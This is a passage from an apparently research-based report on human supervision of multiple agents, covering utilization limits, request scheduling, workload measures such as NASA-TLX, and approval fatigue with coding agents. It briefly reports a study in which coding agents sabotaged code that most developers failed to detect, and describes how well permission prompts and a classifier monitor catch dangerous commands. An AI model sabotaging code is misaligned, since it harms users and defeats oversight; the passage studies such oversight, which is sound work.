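Many designers treat 70% utilization, or being busy 70% of the time, as the most a supervisor can sustain. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies supporting this limit, and Lee, Kolling and Lewis review its origins in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control*. In 1978, Schmidt combined a queueing model with simulations of air traffic control and found that delays rose rapidly as controllers' utilization increased from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain found that performance declined significantly when people redirecting cruise missiles were busy more than 70% of the time. A 2010 study of operators who controlled several drones with the help of planning software found a similar effect.

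Arithmetic partly explains Schmidt's result. In the simple queue above, the average wait is 1.9 times the length of a decision at 65% utilization, 2.3 times at 70%, and 3 times at 75%. The wait rises by more than half over this range, with no jump at 70%. It rises by a similar proportion between 50% and 60%, and much faster above 80%. The missile study is stronger evidence about people because it measured their performance.

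Lee and colleagues ran their own test with 28 people from the University of Pittsburgh, none of them air traffic controllers. On a simplified radar screen, participants chose a speed for each incoming aircraft to keep it from coming too close to any other. They worked continuously for about 1 to 4 minutes at a time, with breaks of about 8 to 30 seconds in between. The researchers calculated utilization from the start of each break, so it rose from 33% or more at the beginning of each work period to 90% at the end.

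The error rate increased gradually with utilization. The fitted line puts it at about 30% at 50% utilization, 33% at 70% and 36% at 90%. Cycle length made no significant difference, and the effects didn't accumulate from one cycle to the next.

This is only narrow evidence against a sharp limit. Participants worked at the same pace throughout each work period, so higher utilization meant more time since their last break, not faster requests or a growing backlog, as happens when a team of agents gets larger. The test is therefore better evidence about short breaks than about how many conflicts a supervisor can accept.

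The right utilization limit depends on how long a conflict can wait. If decisions average 90 seconds and the deadline is 4 minutes, a supervisor at 70% utilization would miss 45% of deadlines in the queue model. To miss no more than 10%, the supervisor would have to stay below about 14% utilization, which allows only five of the agents in the first table. Even with no queue, the supervisor would miss 7%, because some decisions take more than 4 minutes. But if the conflicts concern tomorrow's schedule, the supervisor's endurance may be the only reason to stop at 70%.

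### Why an average hides simultaneous requests

Low average utilization doesn't guarantee short waits. Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, estimate the load on one person in charge of ten robot arms that practise tasks such as putting a test tube in its place. Each arm practises a task and its reverse in turn, so that undoing the task sets the scene for the next attempt. A person has to help only when this automatic reset fails. If each of N robots runs for a time T_auto and needs help for a total of T_int, the person's utilization is

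N × T_int / T_auto.

In the test-tube task, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation. At that rate, ten robots would need help totaling 30.8% of the operating time. The ten-robot figures for the other three tasks ranged from 8.5% to 23.6%. Qiao and colleagues calculated these percentages from measurements of one robot and never ran ten together. They warn that such averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

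Suppose each of the ten robots needs its 42 seconds of help in one uninterrupted block. If the requests arrive at random, the queue model gives an average wait of 19 seconds. If all ten robots stop at the same moment, the average wait is 189 seconds, and the last robot waits 9 × 42 seconds, or more than 6 minutes. The person is equally busy over the whole run in both cases.

Requests from agents that work together are likely to arrive in bunches, because one event can affect many of them. For example, a strong headwind drains every drone's battery, and then they all need the pad. In the MIT experiment, most of the queueing time in the busier sessions with active support came from a few large queues that formed late in the session, when the operator had to deal with several difficult changes at once.

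Qiao and colleagues propose staggering the robots' schedules and stopping only the robot that needs help, though they haven't tested how well this works. The drone operator could similarly stagger departures so that the batteries don't run low together. For that purpose, a record of the most conflicts open at once and how long the last one waited is more useful than the average number of conflicts per hour.

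### The order in which the supervisor takes requests

When several conflicts are open, the supervisor has to choose where to start. Suppose three alerts appear within seconds of each other:

| Conflict, in order of arrival | Time to decide | Must be settled within |
|---|---|---|
| Two drones plan to use the same stretch of airspace | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Drones A and B both need the charging pad | 3 minutes | 4 minutes |
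| Two deliveries are due at the same landing spot | 1 minute | 8 minutes |

A supervisor who takes requests in order of arrival settles the charging pad request after 5 minutes, which is too late. Taking the shortest decision first gives the lowest average completion time, 3.3 minutes compared with 4.3 for arrival order, but settles the charging pad request last, after 6 minutes. Taking the earliest deadline first settles every request in time. When all the requests are already open and the supervisor knows how long each decision will take, this order meets every deadline whenever any order can.

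Handling conflicts in order of deadline can fail badly when there is too much work. Suppose three conflicts each take 3 minutes to settle and are due in 2, 4 and 7 minutes. A supervisor who takes them in that order finishes after 3, 6 and 9 minutes and misses all three deadlines. The supervisor can't settle the first conflict in time, but if the software immediately applies its default to that one, the supervisor can settle the other two in time.

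Many conflicts have no sharp deadline but do more harm the longer they wait. If a conflict does c units of harm for every minute it is open and takes s minutes to decide, the supervisor minimizes total harm by taking conflicts in order of c/s, highest first. Suppose one conflict does 6 units of harm a minute and takes 4 minutes to decide, while another does 2 units a minute and takes 1 minute. Taking the shorter one first makes the other wait 1 minute, which adds 6 units of harm. The reverse order makes the shorter one wait 4 minutes, which adds 8. The conflict that does less harm per minute should therefore go first, because it delays the other one so little.

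The order also affects who waits over a whole shift. Take 10 agents whose conflicts are 80% easy ones that last exactly 60 seconds and 20% hard ones that last exactly 210. Utilization is 56% in every row of this table:

| Order | Average wait, easy conflicts | Average wait, hard conflicts | Average wait, all conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 84 seconds | 84 seconds | 84 seconds |
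| Easy first | 52 seconds | 119 seconds | 66 seconds |
| Hard first | 113 seconds | 50 seconds | 101 seconds |

A manager who judges the supervisor by average wait would favour "easy first". That may be the wrong choice if the hard conflicts are the ones that could lead to the loss of an aircraft.

Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate which robot a participant should have attended to at each point in the maze task, and compared this with the robot the participant chose. The share of good choices fell as the number of robots rose. Software could sort the alerts by deadline and show roughly how long each decision will take, which would leave the supervisor more time to resolve the conflicts. But the sorting is itself a priority function, so a supervisor who always works from the top of the list will handle a conflict in the wrong order if its deadline estimate is wrong.

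## Measuring the supervisor's workload

Utilization measures how often a supervisor is busy, but not how hard the work is. Two drone operators might each spend half of every hour resolving conflicts, one comfortably and the other close to making mistakes. Workload is the demand of a task relative to the person's capacity. No instrument measures it directly, so researchers infer it from what people report, how well they perform and how their bodies react.

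### NASA-TLX and its calculation

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. A group at NASA's Ames Research Center developed it over three years and more than 40 experiments. The paper-and-pencil version comes from *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (Hart, 1986).

After a task, the person rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a high rating means the person thinks they did badly. The person also picks the factor that contributed more to the workload in each of the 15 possible pairs. A factor's weight is the number of times the person picks it, from 0 to 5. The score is the sum of each rating multiplied by its weight, divided by 15.

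| Factor | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 310 | 15 | 1,000 |

The weighted score is 1,000 / 15 = 66.7, while the plain mean of the ratings is 310 / 6 = 51.7. The weighted score is higher because this person gave the most weight to the factors they rated highest. Physical demand has a weight of one sixth in the plain mean but zero in the weighted score.

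In *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, Hart and Staveland (1988) justify the weights by arguing that people mean different things by "workload" and that tasks load people in different ways. Many researchers skip the weights anyway to save time. In *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies*, Pahr and Di Bartolomeo (2025) tested the effect of skipping them. Participants did a chart-reading task, rated it with a version of NASA-TLX, and then used NASA-TLX again to rate the work of filling in the questionnaire.

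The seven people who completed the full version scored the chart task at 65.29 with weights and 51.81 without. The ten who completed the short version scored it at 50. The full version took a median of 156 seconds, against 81 for the short one, and people found it more frustrating. These groups are too small to show which version is better, but the 13-point gap within one group shows that a weighted score from one experiment isn't comparable with an unweighted score from another. Pahr and Di Bartolomeo also cite a review by Hart of 29 comparisons, in which the unweighted version was sometimes more sensitive than the original, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive.

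The evidence that the questionnaire gives stable results is reasonable but old. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), a review of questionnaires for research on people and robots, notes that the 1986 package reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability. Hart and Staveland partly filled that gap two years later by having people rate the same tasks again after four weeks. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

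A NASA-TLX score of 60 has no fixed meaning, because there is no objective amount of workload to check it against. An operator can use the scale to compare two ways of handling the same conflicts, but not to tell when a supervisor is overloaded.

### Equal totals, different parts

HORUS is a mixed-reality headset interface for managing several robots. Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto (2025) had two groups of ten people search offices for five hidden markers with two wheeled robots. One group used HORUS, which let them send the robots to points on a small map and drive them when necessary. The other group could only drive the robots by joystick. The HORUS group finished in 8 minutes 42 seconds on average and the other group in 11 minutes 17 seconds, but their overall workload ratings were almost the same.

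| Rating, from 1 (low) to 5 (high) | HORUS | Driving only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Physical demand | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Temporal demand | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Performance | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effort | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Frustration | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Overall (plain mean) | 2.43 | 2.48 |

Weighting the six ratings could have given either interface the higher score. If everyone had given mental demand a weight of 5, effort 4, performance 3, physical demand 2, temporal demand 1 and frustration 0, HORUS would have scored 2.82 and driving 2.57. If they had given frustration a weight of 5, temporal demand 4, effort 3, mental demand 2, performance 1 and physical demand 0, HORUS would have scored 2.32 and driving 2.65.

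Adekoya and colleagues conclude that HORUS significantly reduced frustration, but their published numbers don't support this. The means and standard deviations for frustration give a t statistic of about 1.8, below the 2.10 needed for significance with groups of this size. The paper reports 2.21. The table also contains at least one error, a standard deviation of 2.38 for the HORUS group's performance ratings. Ten ratings between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation above 2.11. HORUS may well be more mentally demanding but less frustrating to use, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

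### Short peaks and ratings during the task

If an operator's load is 30 out of 100 for 55 minutes and 90 for the 5 minutes in which several drones need the pad at once, the average over the hour is 35, the same as for a constant load of 35. A single rating after the session can't distinguish the two cases, even if the operator remembers everything.

Hart and Staveland point out that each moment's experience gives way to the next, so a workload rating given afterwards can draw only on what the operator remembers. The operator might forget a busy five minutes or let them affect the rating for the whole hour. *NASA Task Load Index (NASA TLX)*, a guide to the method, assumes that each controller in an air traffic simulation fills in one form per exercise.

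Supervisors can rate their workload after the session by watching a replay that stops after each part for a rating. According to NASA's manual for the computer version of its Task Load Index, such ratings agreed closely with ratings given at the time in a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation. Using a replay avoids interrupting supervisors while they work, but takes up time afterwards.

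The alternative is to collect ratings while the person works. Stein (1985), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload*, tried this with ten controllers in one-hour simulations. *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* describes a later version with five buttons for five levels of workload, the lowest of which means having nothing to do. When a light flashes, the controller presses the button that matches their workload at that moment. In *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), ISA ratings correlated significantly with ratings given after a tracking task and with heart rate variability.

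The interval between workload ratings determines which peaks they record. If a 2-minute peak starts at a random time, a rating every 5 minutes has only a 40% chance of falling within it, while a rating every 2 minutes always does. With ratings every 2 minutes, a button press that takes 3 seconds uses 2.5% of the supervisor's time. The short NASA-TLX takes 81 seconds and would use about two thirds.

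Even a quick workload rating can disturb people's work. *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* describes a method in which people grade several factors as low, medium or high. It reports that SWAT disturbed controllers' work more than the five buttons did, and warns that the buttons may also disturb work under heavy load. When researchers gave SWAT after an exercise instead, it wasn't sensitive enough to distinguish heavy strain from light.

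Supervisors who rate their workload by pressing a button when prompted may be too busy to answer when their workload is highest. Ignoring the missing answers would make the average workload rating too low, so researchers should record how long each answer took and report the unanswered prompts separately.

### Secondary tasks and response times

Researchers can also give the supervisor a small secondary task, such as pressing a pedal at the sound of a tone. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little attention to spare. Verwey and Veltman (1996), in *Detecting Short Periods of Elevated Workload*, compared nine methods with 12 people who drove a car while a visual or mental task raised their workload for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Subjective ratings and secondary-task performance both detected loads that lasted only 10 seconds, so they are good candidates for detecting a burst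 of conflicts. However, supervising drones is very different from driving, so researchers should first check that these methods work for drone supervisors.

An extra task, such as answering a tone, adds to the workload it is meant to measure, and some people will concentrate on it at the expense of the main task. It may also miss workload of a different kind from its own. A supervisor could find a tone easy to answer while looking at a map, but hard to answer during a radio call. Using a minor duty that the supervisor already has, such as acknowledging routine messages, is less intrusive, provided that everyone has the same instructions about which task comes first.

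Researchers can measure workload by timing people's main task, without giving them an extra one. Porat and colleagues did this with five experienced military drone operators, who each checked the condition of five aircraft against a paper list. Checking one aircraft took 5 minutes, and the operators called the work exhausting within an hour. With a new display that showed all the aircraft together and marked abnormal values, the check took 2 minutes, and operators noticed most faults within about 5 seconds.

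The five participants were no quicker with the new display at finding the cause of a fault, which took 13 minutes on average with the paper list. Measuring only that time would have missed the improvement in other measures. Practice may explain some of that improvement, because the same five people tried the displays in order, at least a month apart.

The check took 2 minutes with both five and ten aircraft. The work may still have been harder with ten, because people can keep up their speed by putting in more effort. A fall in response time is also ambiguous, because a supervisor may decide faster when the conflict is easy or when four other conflicts are waiting.

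### Signals from the body

Under mental load, the heart tends to beat faster and more evenly, the pupils widen and blinks become shorter. Sensors can record these changes without interrupting the supervisor, but many other things also affect them, including anxiety, movement and light.

Zhang (2017), in *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had to abandon pupil size as a workload measure because participants looked back and forth between white paper and a darker screen, and the change in light would have hidden any effect of workload. Heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats, needed at least 5 minutes of recording, so it couldn't have located a 2-minute burst within a session.

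Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, used pupil size to measure workload. Thirty volunteers supervised six simulated drones, once with a conventional display and once with one that suggested which drone to attend to next. The pupil measurements pointed to less workload with the new display. But they were averaged over the whole session, so they can't show peaks in workload. The new display also turned parts of the screen red when a drone had 5 seconds left, which could itself have affected pupil size.

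The kind of work also affects blink counts. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) describes an experiment in which people blinked less as a tracking task became harder, but not as mental arithmetic did. Blink counts might therefore reflect the effort of searching for a drone on the map but miss the effort of working out which battery will last longer.

Brain activity seems to be a more direct measure of workload. Electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage. In one technique, researchers play a series of tones with an occasional odd one, and the brain's response to the odd tone tends to shrink when another task takes up attention. This response is so small that researchers usually have to average it over many tones, and the electrodes also pick up voltages from eye movements and tense muscles. These problems are manageable in a laboratory, but much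 harder to handle when a supervisor keeps looking from screen to screen and talking.

### One experiment, several answers

Zhang's experiment shows how much the results of these methods can differ. The 48 participants had no experience supervising drones. Each controlled one simulated drone through one of three interfaces, changing its altitude, dropping a payload, dealing with alarms and answering questions about the mission. Everyone did two slow runs of 8.5 minutes and two fast runs of 5.5 minutes. Every run had the same number of events, so events came about one and a half times as often in the fast runs.

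| Measure | Slow runs | Fast runs | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX, 0 to 100 | 40 | 47 | 0.0002 |
| Increase in heart rate | 4.7% | 5.7% | 0.068 |
| Decrease in blink duration | 10.1% | 12.7% | 0.092 |
| Correct answers about the mission | 90.6% | 88.9% | 0.31 |

The heart and blink figures are relative to each person's own readings. Every measure in the table shifted toward higher workload, but only the change in the ratings was statistically significant. Heart rate variability showed no effect of speed (p = 0.85).

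Zhang suggests that the fast runs weren't fast enough to change people's physical state. The signals may also have been too noisy. The increase in heart rate had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points, while the average difference between slow and fast runs was only 1 point. The ratings were also more likely to show a difference, because one of the six items asks about the pace of the task and people could tell that it had changed. But that item can't fully explain the result, because ratings of mental demand also rose significantly.

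Average NASA-TLX scores were 38 with the best interface, 44 with the middle one and 49 with the worst. Blink duration also differed between interfaces, but the heart measures didn't. On the NASA-TLX subscales, faster runs raised mental, physical and temporal demand and worsened people's ratings of their own performance, while the choice of interface affected effort and frustration.

NASA-TLX and the blink measure had a correlation of only 0.14 across all the runs. One reason workload measures can disagree is that people can try harder to maintain their performance, which raises their workload ratings but not their errors. Others may give up on part of the task, which makes the work feel easier but worsens the results. Performance can also improve without the work feeling easier. With a machine's advice, the air traffic controllers resolved conflicts earlier but rated their workload no lower.

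When workload measures disagree, researchers may be tempted to report only the one that gave a significant result. With five independent measures and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Researchers should therefore choose the main measure before they see the data. They should also keep its format the same throughout, because Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings 7 points higher on a computer than on paper. That difference is as large as the one between Zhang's slow and fast runs.

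### What to record when a supervisor settles conflicts

None of these methods was designed for conflicts between agents, but a system that already sends alerts and receives answers can log most of the data a study needs.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Conflicts per hour | Count every conflict, including those that a rule or default settled, and note which ones reached the supervisor |
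| Waiting time | From the alert until the supervisor opens the conflict, separating time spent on other conflicts from time when the supervisor hadn't noticed the alert |
| Time per decision | From opening the conflict to the answer, leaving out any interruptions |
| Reversals | Each decision that the supervisor later changes, and whether new information prompted the change |
| Errors | Decisions that reviewers judge wrong given what the supervisor could have known at the time |
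| Ratings during the task | A single button press every 2 minutes or so, with the delay before each answer |

These measures are most useful together. Suppose three alerts reach the drone operator within half a minute:

| Conflict | Alert | Opened | Decided | Wait | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared airspace | 14:02:00 | 14:02:10 | 14:03:40 | 10 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Charging pad | 14:02:20 | 14:03:40 | 14:04:25 | 80 seconds | 45 seconds |
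| Landing spot | 14:02:30 | 14:04:25 | 14:04:45 | 115 seconds | 20 seconds |

The operator pressed button 2 at 14:02 and button 5 at 14:04. At 14:06, with no new information, the operator reversed the decision about the landing spot.

Each decision took less time than the one before. The high rating and the reversal suggest that the operator was rushing, although the later conflicts may have been easier. Researchers could test this by presenting the landing-spot conflict again in a quiet period and seeing whether the operator takes longer and chooses differently.

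## What frequent or rare requests do to the supervisor's decisions

The operator who reversed the landing-spot decision was probably short of time. But frequent requests can also change decisions even when the supervisor has enough time for each one. A person who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next without reading it. Someone who moves between several agents may forget what each was doing, and someone whose screen shows steady progress may stop checking the work itself. When requests are rare, the supervisor's attention may be elsewhere when one comes.

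### Approval as a habit

Claude Code originally used management by consent. Unless a rule already allowed an action, the program showed a permission prompt and waited for the user's approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue" and reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented before starting work.

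A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user approves 97 and refuses 3. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to plant a request they should refuse.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt per tester with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of those that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more earlier prompts.

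Anthropic then tested its "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a separate classifier based on a language model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode's classifier blocked 89.0% of the commands and let 116 through. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

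Anthropic ran the study while making auto mode the default for several of its paid plans, so it had an interest in the result. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than people at work. Fatigue could also explain the decline over a session, since testers who had seen 50 prompts were probably more tired. If Anthropic didn't choose the position of the planted command at random, those testers may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

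Many users avoid permission requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and Anthropic considers many of these rules broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Asking too often can therefore lead people to write a priority rule in a hurry, without the testing it needs.

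Approving one agent's action is a different decision from choosing between two agents' proposals. At a permission prompt, approval lets the work continue and is nearly always right. At the charging pad, either choice delays one of the drones, and the operator has to read enough to tell the proposals apart. Anthropic's percentages are therefore not a basis for predicting how often a supervisor would settle a conflict wrongly.

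The operator could still form a habit if giving the pad to the same kind of drone were nearly always right, or if the software marked a recommended answer and the operator only had to confirm it. One could test for this as Anthropic does, by occasionally presenting the operator with a simulated conflict in which the usual answer is plainly wrong.

### Losing track of several agents

For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers at Microsoft who regularly ran several coding agents at once, most often three. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents added work. One participant, after concentrating on the details in one window, returned to another and "couldn't remember or even find" the instructions given there.

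The developers most consistently missed agents' questions and errors, even though these needed an immediate response. A developer would check a session and find that it had been stuck for some time, which adds to the waiting times discussed earlier. Seven of the 14 developers kept files of decisions and results, partly so that they could resume the work later.

Losing context can change a supervisor's decision as well as delay it. A supervisor who no longer remembers why drone B is inspecting the line can look it up or guess. Guessing is quicker, but a conflict involves at least two agents, so the supervisor may end up guessing about more than one.

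Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot to help with these problems. Its planning screen points out tasks that would change the same file and suggests doing them in sequence. It also keeps a summary of each agent's work, and a dashboard highlights any agent that needs an answer.

In a within-subjects experiment, sixteen Microsoft employees each worked both with and without the tool. They had 20 minutes for each of two projects, and the researchers balanced the order of the conditions and which project was paired with which condition. Each project had six tasks, including a pair that changed the same file and a pair in which one task depended on the other. The last five rows of the table are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

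| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 4.19 | 5.69 | 0.018 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 | 0.003 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 | 0.002 |
| Effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 | <0.001 |
| Disruption from switching | 4.50 | 2.69 | <0.001 |
| Noticing that an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 | <0.001 |
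| Control over the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 | 0.414 |
| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 | 0.603 |

Participants completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot than without it. They reported being much better at noticing when an agent needed them, but not significantly better at fixing the problem. Asked which condition made the agents' output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

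### Checking less

Some participants said they inspected the work less closely with ParallelPilot. One felt inclined to keep moving forward and was less likely to ask the agent follow-up questions. Another described "giving up my internal representation" of what the agents were doing.

Two participants suggested that switching between agents in their usual setup refreshed their memory, because each switch forced them to work out again what an agent was doing and how far it had got. ParallelPilot removed much of that effort, but also some of the familiarity they would need to step in. The same could happen to a drone operator with a tidy screen of green and yellow symbols.

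The experiment can't show whether less inspection let more mistakes through. Participants didn't have to review or merge code in either condition, and the researchers checked only that each completed task corresponded to an actual change in the code. The participants were also new to ParallelPilot, so the experiment provides little evidence about habits that take weeks to form.

Other evidence suggests that developers do miss serious problems. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect the agent's sabotage. Even with explicit warnings, 56% accepted the malicious code.

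Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. While 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities, such as tracking changes across files, sessions or agents, as very or extremely mentally demanding. About half of the respondents (101) reported both a reduced workload and this level of mental demand.

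If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect about 52% of developers (0.83 × 0.63) to give both. The observed share is almost the same, so developers whose workload had fallen seem to have found supervision about as demanding as the others did. An employer who asks only whether agents save work would not learn how demanding they are to supervise.

The survey also distinguishes reviewing code from approving actions. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agents' code and 67% among the rest, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make respondents more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with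 43% of those who weren't. This association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long respondents had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions.

These habits are self-reported, and a quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't measure how many requests each person received. Their hypothesis, which they leave for others to test, is that people review requests less closely as a session goes on. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study supports this, within that study's limits.

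### When requests are rare

A supervisor who receives very few requests has time to read each one properly, but may not be following events when one arrives. Hart (2010) studied this at MIT in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Thirty people each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map, and there were only four hidden targets to find, with a new one becoming detectable at the start of each hour. Software prompted participants to consider a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group.

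Three people worked in the room at a time, each on a separate mission, with internet access, magazines, food and their own phones. Required work took up 1.9% of their time on average. Video recordings showed that they gave the mission their full attention for 34% of the session, divided their attention between it and something else for 22%, and gave it no attention for 44%. Full attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

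Participants also created extra searches and asked for extra plans, which brought the time they spent interacting with the system to 11.4%, about six times what the mission required. This total didn't differ significantly between the groups, even though one received prompts three times as often as another. A few more requests may therefore not make a bored supervisor any busier.

People who interacted more found and destroyed targets faster, but automated target tracking worked less well for them, apparently because they kept interrupting it. Crandall and Cummings saw something similar when participants with only two robots kept changing the robots' routes.

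Low workload didn't necessarily lower performance. Hart's participants did better in some respects and worse in others than people in an earlier, busier experiment, although the earlier sessions lasted only 10 minutes. Participants in Hart's experiment who paid closer attention tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was moderate (0.37) and just short of conventional significance (p = 0.056). The experiment also didn't include any conflicts between agents that a supervisor had to resolve within minutes.

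Such a conflict would be harder for a distracted supervisor, who has to notice the alert and then catch up on what both agents were doing. Suppose a drone operator is distracted 44% of the time and, when distracted, takes an exponentially distributed time to notice an alert, averaging 2 minutes. Catching up takes another minute, and deciding takes one more. To meet the 4-minute limit at the charging pad, the distracted operator has to notice the alert within 2 minutes, and the chance of taking longer is exp(−1), or 37%. The operator would miss 0.44 × 0.37 = 16% of these deadlines despite having almost nothing to do. The queue model would predict hardly any delay because it includes only the time spent on other requests.

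A loud alarm would help a supervisor notice a request sooner, but the supervisor would still need as long to catch up. Lack of practice may also matter. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people get less practice at catching failures as a system becomes more reliable. An operator who last settled a charging conflict months ago may forget to check whether the laboratory can wait.

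### Fewer and larger decisions

One remedy is to ask the supervisor to approve a whole plan instead of each step. The drone operator could approve a charging schedule for the shift, including which drones give way if a headwind drains the batteries. If this takes 10 minutes and replaces twenty decisions of 90 seconds, it saves 20 minutes, and the operator decides when no drone is about to run out of power. However, a mistake in the schedule could affect all twenty conflicts.

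Users rejected 39% of plans, perhaps because they look at plans more closely than at single commands. But plans may also contain more to object to, and users may find it easier to ask for changes before work has begun. Anthropic didn't plant faulty plans, so there is no catch rate for plans to compare with the 13.6% for commands.

In the 2026 survey, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65%), which also supports settling the plan first. Some respondents (34%) stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start. They also propose matching permissions to risk, so that harmless actions go ahead, risky ones need approval and some are never allowed. They haven't tested whether either change improves decisions.

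Filtering out routine requests could help the person catch more of the dangerous ones. At the rates in Anthropic's study, if a dangerous request arrives after 90 harmless ones, a person who has answered them all refuses it about 5% of the time. If software settles nine tenths of the harmless requests but also wrongly approves a tenth of the dangerous ones, the person has answered only 9 requests and refuses about 17% of the dangerous ones they see. They therefore stop about 15% of all dangerous requests (0.9 × 0.17). That is three times as many as without the filter, if the number of earlier prompts causes the decline in refusals, but 85% still go ahead, so filtering can't replace a check that blocks dangerous actions automatically.

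### Grouping requests

Requests that can wait may be easier to handle if they are grouped by agent. Suppose four agents each send three requests, and the supervisor needs 20 seconds to recall an agent's work whenever the next request comes from a different agent. If the supervisor handles the twelve requests in random order, this happens 10 times on average, including the first request, and takes 200 seconds in total. Handling each agent's requests together reduces this to 4 times and 80 seconds.

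When requests conflict, it is better to group them by the contested resource, so that the supervisor sees drone A's and drone B's requests for the pad side by side.

Grouping requests also delays some answers, and a button that approves a whole group at once would make it even easier to approve out of habit. ParallelPilot offers only indirect evidence for grouping, because it showed all the agents' questions on one screen but didn't hold questions back to present them together. Participants found switching less disruptive, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the shared screen from the effects of the planning tool or the summaries.

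### Support that appears only when needed

Software can also stay in the background until the supervisor seems to need help, but it is hard to decide when that is. A system that reacts to high workload helps only after trouble has started, so in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tried to catch decisions that would cause trouble later.

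In an experiment at Delft, participants controlled simulated aircraft by changing headings. When a participant turned an aircraft, the software counted how many pairs of aircraft were now on course to come too close within 5 minutes. It compared this count with the counts for four alternative turns. If the participant's turn had created more new conflicts than the best alternative, the software recorded the decision as "self-complicating".

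After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, the software offered resolution advisories for 30 seconds. It used management by exception, in which the participant had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the software carried it out automatically.

Eighteen students and staff took part, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers analysed data from 16. Everyone worked through the same traffic, with nine built-in conflicts, in each of the three conditions and once without advisories. The traffic was rotated each time to disguise the repetition.

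Earlier help led to safer traffic. When the software offered advisories after a participant had made one decision that complicated their own situation, participants created about eight further conflicts per run, fewer than when it offered none or waited for three such decisions. They also set off fewer short-term conflict alerts than in any other condition. The software was offering help for 24% of the time in this condition, and for less when it waited for more of these decisions.

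Participants accepted about 85% of the advisories overall, but their workload ratings didn't fall significantly. With earlier help, they attributed less of their workload to mental demand and more to effort and frustration. IJtsma and colleagues conclude that more support increased frustration and reduced acceptance, although neither change was statistically significant.

The participants' comments make the frustration believable. Some said they had deliberately put two aircraft on conflicting courses to solve a more urgent problem, intending to turn one again later. The software had no information about the planned turn, so it recorded the conflict as a mistake and interrupted with advice. The researchers suggest it may be better to help controllers see the situation and leave the decision to them, at least until software can infer what they intend.

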